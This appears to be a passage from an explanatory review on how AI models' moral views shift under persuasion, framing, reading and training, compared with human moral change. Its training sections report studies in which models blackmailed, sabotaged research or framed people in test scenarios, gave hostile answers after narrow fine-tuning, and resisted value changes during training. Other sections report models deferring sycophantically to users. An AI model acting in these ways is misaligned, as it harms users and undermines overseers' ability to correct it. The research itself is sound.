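Newer models seem less likely to adopt a position falsely presented as their own previous answer. Wang and Koch chose a position that a model had not taken and presented it as a previous answer from the model itself, the user or another AI. GPT-4o switched to that position in 91% of trials when it was attributed to the model, 44% when it was attributed to the user and 17% when it was attributed to another AI. The figures were 13%, 11% and 8% for the newer GPT-5.4, and 19%, 12% and 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of the eight models tested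 switched more often when the position was attributed to the user than when it was attributed to the model.

But resisting one kind of influence evidently doesn't guarantee resisting another. When the prompt told GPT-5.4 to consider the same kind of position while answering, it adopted the position in 85% of trials, compared with 76% for GPT-4o. It also gave way to three opponents more often, in 60% of trials compared with 43% for GPT-4o.

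The distance between a model's view and the position argued for also matters. When Wang and Koch gave models an argument for a position no more than two points from their own on the seven-point scale, six of the eight moved between 31% and 50% of the way towards it on average. When the position was at least four points away, the same six moved only 7% to 24% of the way. People also tend to accept views near their own more readily than distant ones.

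Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, found something similar in much newer models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The models chose a word to complete a sentence, sometimes after reading that ten other participants had all chosen the same alternative. Reading this raised the rate at which a model chose the alternative by 49 percentage points if it was a word the model sometimes picked anyway. The increase was 30 points if the model had never picked the word but it was close in meaning to the model's favourite, and zero if its meaning was very different.

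Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that someone could therefore lead a model a long way through a series of small steps. They did not test this, and choosing a word is not a moral judgment, but the moral experiment gives some reason to expect the same pattern in moral judgments.

### Long conversations and long texts

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, had pairs of models debate moral dilemmas and whether to answer risky requests, then compared their positions before and after. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 55% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 25%. When the other model tried to persuade GPT-5 by supplying information, the figure rose to 73%.

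They also tested actions by giving models a task in which each tool implied a moral or political position, as choosing a vegan restaurant might. After the debates, GPT-5's choices changed in 41% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 40%, so Claude's actions changed more often than its stated views. In another test with persuaders, stated views changed mostly in the first few rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on.

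Reading had smaller effects. After reading long political texts, Grok 4 changed 27% of its answers to political survey questions and GPT-5 changed 13.5%, and their stated views generally moved towards the politics of the text. When the models instead researched the topics online, Grok 4 changed 11% of its answers and GPT-5 changed 2%. Geng and colleagues think these changes were smaller because the research software collected short excerpts and summaries rather than whole books.

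The effect of reading does not seem to come from the information most relevant to each question. On a smaller set of topics, Grok 4 changed its answer 90% of the time after reading conservative texts, and it still did so after the researchers blanked out the 200 most relevant sentences. The general outlook of a text may matter more than its specific arguments, though the method for finding relevant sentences could have missed some.

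The figures for debate probably overstate how easily models change in ordinary use. For the risky requests, the researchers chose cases where one model had agreed to help and the other had refused. They also asked for the final answers immediately, so the experiments do not show whether a shift would last if the conversation moved to another subject.

### The same conflict, told differently

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva told the Reddit conflicts in different ways while trying to keep the facts the same. Small edits, such as a different time of day, changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as repeating the question would change. Telling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%.

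The loss of the forum's usual language and format may explain more of the effect than the change in point of view. Both retellings removed that language, and the one that kept the first person still changed 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person version.

The way the researchers asked for a verdict mattered at least as much. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 23% of verdicts on the original stories. Across a larger sample of original and edited stories, models blamed the narrator alone in 38% of cases when they had to choose from a list of verdicts, compared with 9% when they received only the story, with no instructions. Models that reason at length before answering were not clearly more consistent. A model's answer about a conflict therefore depends partly on how the question is asked, as pollsters also find with people.

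Models do not always side with the person telling the story. In one case, a man asked whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's decision to drink tea when caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models said nobody was at fault. When the researchers replaced his question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him.

A stricter test is to present a conflict from each person's side in turn. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, found that a small Gemma 4 model sided with both narrators in 45.3% of cases. That may be correct when nobody is at fault, but a high rate suggests deference. Training the model to produce better arguments made its verdicts more stable but hardly less dependent on the user. The share of verdicts that changed when the options were reordered fell from 14.3% to 6.6%, but the model still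 sided with both narrators in 44.0% of cases.

Putting four well-chosen examples in the context worked better on both measures, without any training. Order then changed only 2.1% of verdicts, and the rate of siding with both narrators fell to 26.8%. But the model also accepted the user's framing of the problem in 29% of posts, up from about 5%.

### Conventions among models

Models can also influence one another in groups. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery and colleagues (2024) had models play a naming game like the one in which Centola and colleagues found a tipping point of about 25% among people. After the models settled on a shared name, the researchers added agents that always used a different one.

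The share of committed agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% in groups of Llama 3 70B to 67% in groups of Llama 2 70B. It depended on the names as well as the model. Models are more likely to choose some names from the start, and replacing one of those names took a larger committed group. Groups of Llama 3.1 70B abandoned a name they were less likely to choose even without any committed agents.

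If moral positions behave the same way, a few persistent agents could more easily bring a group back to a view favoured by its training than move it away from one. But names for things carry no moral weight, and *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cautions that language models are still unreliable stand-ins for people in social simulations. The new conventions also existed only in the agents' contexts, so deleting the record of earlier rounds would return each agent to the preferences in its weights.

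## How training changes an AI model's values, and how far this resembles human change

Developers train a model's weights in several stages, any of which can lastingly alter how it answers a moral question.

### One question through the stages of training

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. This includes arguments for and against immigration, and the model gets better at predicting both. After pretraining, it may answer the question from either side or follow it with another question.

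In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example conversations with good answers. If most of the answers to political questions set out both sides, the model will tend to do the same on immigration, even if none of the examples mention it.

In preference optimisation, people compare two answers to the same question, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they prefer. Another AI model can make the comparison instead, using written principles. If those principles include balance on disputed political questions, the comparing model will prefer an answer that weighs both sides of the immigration debate to one that calls for closing the border.

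Preference optimisation usually keeps the model close to where it started. In a common method called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), training tries to maximise

average rating − β × (distance from the starting model)

where a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. If there are only two possible answers, the ideal result with the standard measure of distance is

new odds = old odds × exp(difference in rating / β)

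Suppose a model opposes immigration in 10% of its answers and supports it in the rest, and the opposing answers get ratings one point higher. With β = 1, the share of opposing answers rises to 23%. With β = 0.25, it rises to 86%. So the same ratings can nudge a model's position or reverse it, depending on the β that the developers choose.

### When the values shift

Bhatia and colleagues trained four small open-weight models and tracked their answers to 550 questions on 11 topics. They adapted the questions from prompts written by people in 75 countries. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications and agreed with 92% of them.

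On immigration, the largest shifts came early in supervised fine-tuning. When the researchers trained a Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, the share of neutral answers rose by 38 percentage points and neared its peak after 9% of the training. When they trained the same model on Alpaca, a set of AI-written tasks, the neutral share rose by 1 point and the supportive share by 15 points.

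The training examples differed in the same way. Across all topics, 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. The datasets' creators mainly wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to take a view on immigration. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat's neutrality comes from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. If so, the example answers passed a tendency of one company's model on to another's. It is unclear whether the Llama model acquired a moderate view of immigration or only learned not to state a view.

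Preference optimisation with two standard datasets had less effect, apparently because the preferred and rejected answers differed mostly in style and seldom in moral position. Bhatia and colleagues describe the change as minimal, but they found that with one dataset and one method, support for immigration rose by 18 points, more than it had with Alpaca, and support for action on climate change rose by 27.

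They then created 9,453 pairs of answers that took opposite sides. When they marked the answers supporting immigration as better, a method called direct preference optimisation raised the Llama model's support by 53 points, while PPO did not change it. When they marked the answers opposing immigration as better, direct preference optimisation moved the model only partway towards opposing it, because the model had rarely given such answers before.

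This pattern, in which early examples set a position and later ratings mostly preserve it, is a little like the impressionable-years hypothesis about people. But a model does not become settled with age, and developers can always fine-tune it again on different examples. However, some models have resisted changes to their values during training.

### Reasons, rules and examples

Training on reasons is the closest counterpart to moral argument. Anthropic says in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that it generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules, and that it tries to explain the rules it does set. It wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out such rules for itself. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses the constitution to generate training data and rank answers, and has kept some absolute bans, such as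 one on helping to make biological weapons.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not cover. Current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to a Reuters report cited by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), and OpenAI is looking for training methods that would help them internalise it.

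Both companies hope that a model which has learned the reasons will do better in unfamiliar cases. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. On average, it behaved badly 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar situations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the answers also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

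The assistant behaved well in both sets of examples, so the difference must come from the rest of the text, which contained more than moral reasoning. To get the better answers, the researchers gave the model extra instructions, which they removed before training. In the most effective version, they told it to acknowledge uncertainty, follow established rules and leave final decisions to humans. Claude may therefore have learned to defer to people and rules as much as to reason about ethics.

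In another set of examples, users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas. Training on only 3 million tokens (pieces of text) of this advice cut the rate of bad behaviour to about 1%, as low as with 85 million tokens of the earlier examples. This depended on the quality of the advice, as the rate was 19% when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution.

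Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found little benefit from giving reasons for rules. They trained copies of an OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, on three constitutions with the same five rules, which included being honest and avoiding harm. The first gave no reasons, the second said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third justified four of the rules by their benefits to America. The three models performed similarly on tests of honesty and harmful behaviour, but when asked to explain their choices, the second cited its constitution and the third cited American interests. This result recalls Haidt's view that people's stated reasons often do not cause their judgments.

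The two results are compatible, because Khursheed and colleagues trained all three of their models on example answers that reasoned about the constitution and varied only the justification behind the rules. The justification they tested was also odd. It said to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on public trust, which is not much of a moral argument, and a better one might have made more difference. They also used only one fairly small model and trained it once on each constitution. There is therefore reasonable evidence that training models on answers that reason through a case helps, but much less evidence that justifying the rules themselves does.

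The choice of examples may matter too. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the Spec's new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once. A model trained on such examples could get them all right without learning which principle should take priority when two conflict.

Fine-tuning only partly resembles persuading a person by argument. A student who reads Rachels on eating meat can find a flaw and reject his conclusion, but fine-tuning on example answers makes a model more likely to produce similar text whether or not the reasoning is valid. Bad arguments in confident prose could therefore change a model as much as good ones, though this is only an inference. Researchers could test it by training two copies of a model on the same good actions, one with sound reasons and the other with reasons that do not support the actions.

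### Whose approval counts

Ratings and published specifications record what some people approve of, so they are the closest counterpart to social norms in AI training. People can change their perception of a norm without changing their own view, as Americans did after the 2015 Supreme Court ruling. Preference optimisation, by contrast, directly makes the approved answer more likely, with no separate step for learning what others think and deciding whether to agree.

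Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and found that the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. The gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. It looks like the difference between a perceived norm and a moral attitude, although the two wordings may just prompt different kinds of answer.

People usually infer norms from those around them, whereas developers choose whose approval a model learns from. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes its Model Spec and sets the boundaries within which other companies and users can direct the model. Under the Spec, models should also follow relevant social norms. Norms on immigration differ between countries and political parties, so someone has to decide which are relevant.

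OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company wants AI that more people can "help shape". *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* (Mor, Abend and colleagues) describes Anthropic's constitution as an attempt to instil the values the company wants Claude to follow. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers around the world now publish such documents but have little independent guidance on writing them. Publication at least lets outsiders see and criticise the norms a company has chosen. They can learn much less from ratings of a model's answers, because a rater may prefer an answer for its moral position or only for its tone.

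### What could replace contact

Contact is the hardest of the three causes to compare with anything in a model's training, and most of the comparison is inference. A model can learn to associate a group with danger, and further training could weaken that association, but nobody knows whether a model has anything like the anxiety that contact may reduce in people. Friendship needs a shared history, which a model normally loses when a conversation ends.

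A model also has no nationality or religion that would make other people an outgroup. The closest thing it has to group membership may be the character developers train it to play. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse in the research-sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

Training on first-person accounts from varied people might give a model part of what people get from contact with another group, since deep canvassing seems to work with a story alone. Accounts by many people should also teach the model more about a group than one person's account repeated many times.

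Pretraining data probably already includes many first-person accounts by refugees, along with accounts by people who want to keep refugees out. A model can learn to predict both without taking either side. Training it on more stories by refugees would make it better at writing like a refugee, which is different from changing what it says refugees are owed. If the stories did change its answers, it could also be because the model was repeating facts or moral opinions they contained.

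In partly similar work at Anthropic, Kutasov and colleagues generated about 12,000 stories, many of them about AI characters who set boundaries, coped with self-criticism or stayed calm in difficult conversations. The stories often described the characters' thoughts and feelings. Adding them to other training documents reduced blackmail and other bad behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. A larger mix of stories and documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

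These stories showed the model how an AI like itself might think and act, so they worked more like role models than like contact with an outgroup. The researchers do not know whether the characters' inner lives mattered or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have had the same effect.

A more direct test would train one copy of a model on refugees' own accounts, a second on the same facts in an impersonal style, and a third on unrelated accounts. If the first copy changed its answers about immigrants' rights more than the second, and became more favourable to groups the accounts did not mention, training on personal stories would seem more like contact between groups.

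### Narrow training, broad change

Training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour widely, whereas the effects of contact generalise only weakly in people. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. When asked questions unrelated to code, the model then sometimes gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model almost never did.

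The effect largely disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause it. One explanation is that the original examples taught the model to act like an assistant who harms its users, and this character then affected its other answers. People may also change more when an experience alters how they see themselves, which an hour with a stranger rarely does.

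The effect is broad but uneven. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted which questions would get worse answers afterward. As with people, the effect depended partly on what the model was like beforehand.

Small amounts of training can also have broad effects that developers want. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 try to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The best solution used just over 2,000 training examples and brought the model's scores on alignment tests almost up to those of Anthropic's finished models.

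Other training has only narrow effects. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on situations much like their blackmail test, it behaved better on that test but not on a wider set of automated tests. A model trained on advice to users did better on the wider set, so the type of example seems to matter as much as the number. The benefits of training on the constitution also lasted through a later round of training, but that round rewarded harmless behaviour too, so it was not a hard test of whether they would last.

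Models and people change differently partly because the interventions differ. Researchers who study contact between groups can offer a few hours of football or conversation to participants who already have decades of other experience. Developers can directly adjust all of a model's weights using thousands of examples. A fairer comparison might be with someone who spends years in a new community, but experimenters cannot randomly assign people to do that.

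### Could AI models slow moral change?

A model trained on people's current opinions may repeat them to millions of people, whose later writing may become training data for the next model. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop could entrench existing values and beliefs, including false ones.

Lock-in would favour whichever view was dominant when it began. If Americans had been consulting a model trained on the opinions of 1988, some of them might not have come to support same-sex marriage. A model trained in 2022 might also have slowed the recent decline in support.

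Qiu and colleagues demonstrate the mechanism with a mathematical model in which *N* − 1 users and one AI estimate an unknown number. Each user gathers evidence and reports a belief to the AI, which combines all the beliefs and reports the result back. The users treat this as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier beliefs. Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each user's belief and λ₂ the weight that each user gives to the AI's. The group never converges on the truth if

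(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

Suppose an AI has 100 users. It gives each user's confidence a weight of 0.1, and each user gives the AI's confidence the same weight. If each user starts with one unit of confidence, the AI accumulates 100 × 0.1 = 10 units, and each user gets 10 × 0.1 = 1 unit back. If both weights are 0.2, each user gets back four units, and early mistakes grow faster than new evidence can correct them. If both are 0.05, each user gets back a quarter of a unit, and the mistakes fade.

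With millions of users, even tiny weights would exceed the threshold, but only if the AI treats every extra user as more evidence. If it gave all the users together no more weight than a single person, λ₁ would be 1/(*N* − 1), and lock-in would occur only if λ₂ > 1, meaning that people trusted the AI more than they trusted themselves. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group gets larger.

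The model also assumes that a true answer exists, and people disagree about whether moral questions have one. Even if moral questions have no true answers, the same loop could make a group more confident than its reasons justify.

Qiu and colleagues used a small language model to simulate 100 people with views on four disputed topics from a Reddit forum. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an AI authority that had read all their views. On every topic, their views converged near one end of the scale. But they received no new evidence and had instructions about how far to trust the authority, so agreement was likely from the start.

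The real-world evidence comes from about a year of conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models, also from WildChat. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in people's messages. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downward after each of three model updates. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed to less variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

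This is weak evidence of lock-in, because people who type about a narrower range of concepts may hold the same opinions as before, and something else that changed around the time of the updates may explain the narrowing. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and want randomised experiments with real users. They also mention forces that work against lock-in, such as fact-checking and abilities that models do not learn from people.

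Developers can also retrain a model when opinion changes, or train it to present several views. Models can change people's minds as well as confirm their existing views, as Costello and colleagues' experiment on immigration showed. Whether AI slows moral change therefore depends on what developers train models to say and how much people trust them.

### The three causes compared

The first two counterparts in the table are established training methods. The third is an inference from the canvassing experiments.

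| Cause of change in people | Nearest counterpart in training | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | Example answers that give reasons, and documents that explain principles | A person can reject a bad argument, but training on a text makes it more probable even if its reasoning is invalid |
| Perceived norms | Ratings and published specifications | People can learn what others approve of without agreeing, but ratings change a model's answers directly, and developers choose whose approval counts |
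| Contact | First-person accounts from varied people | A model has no lasting friendships or ordinary outgroup, and it can learn to predict a story without its view of the group changing |
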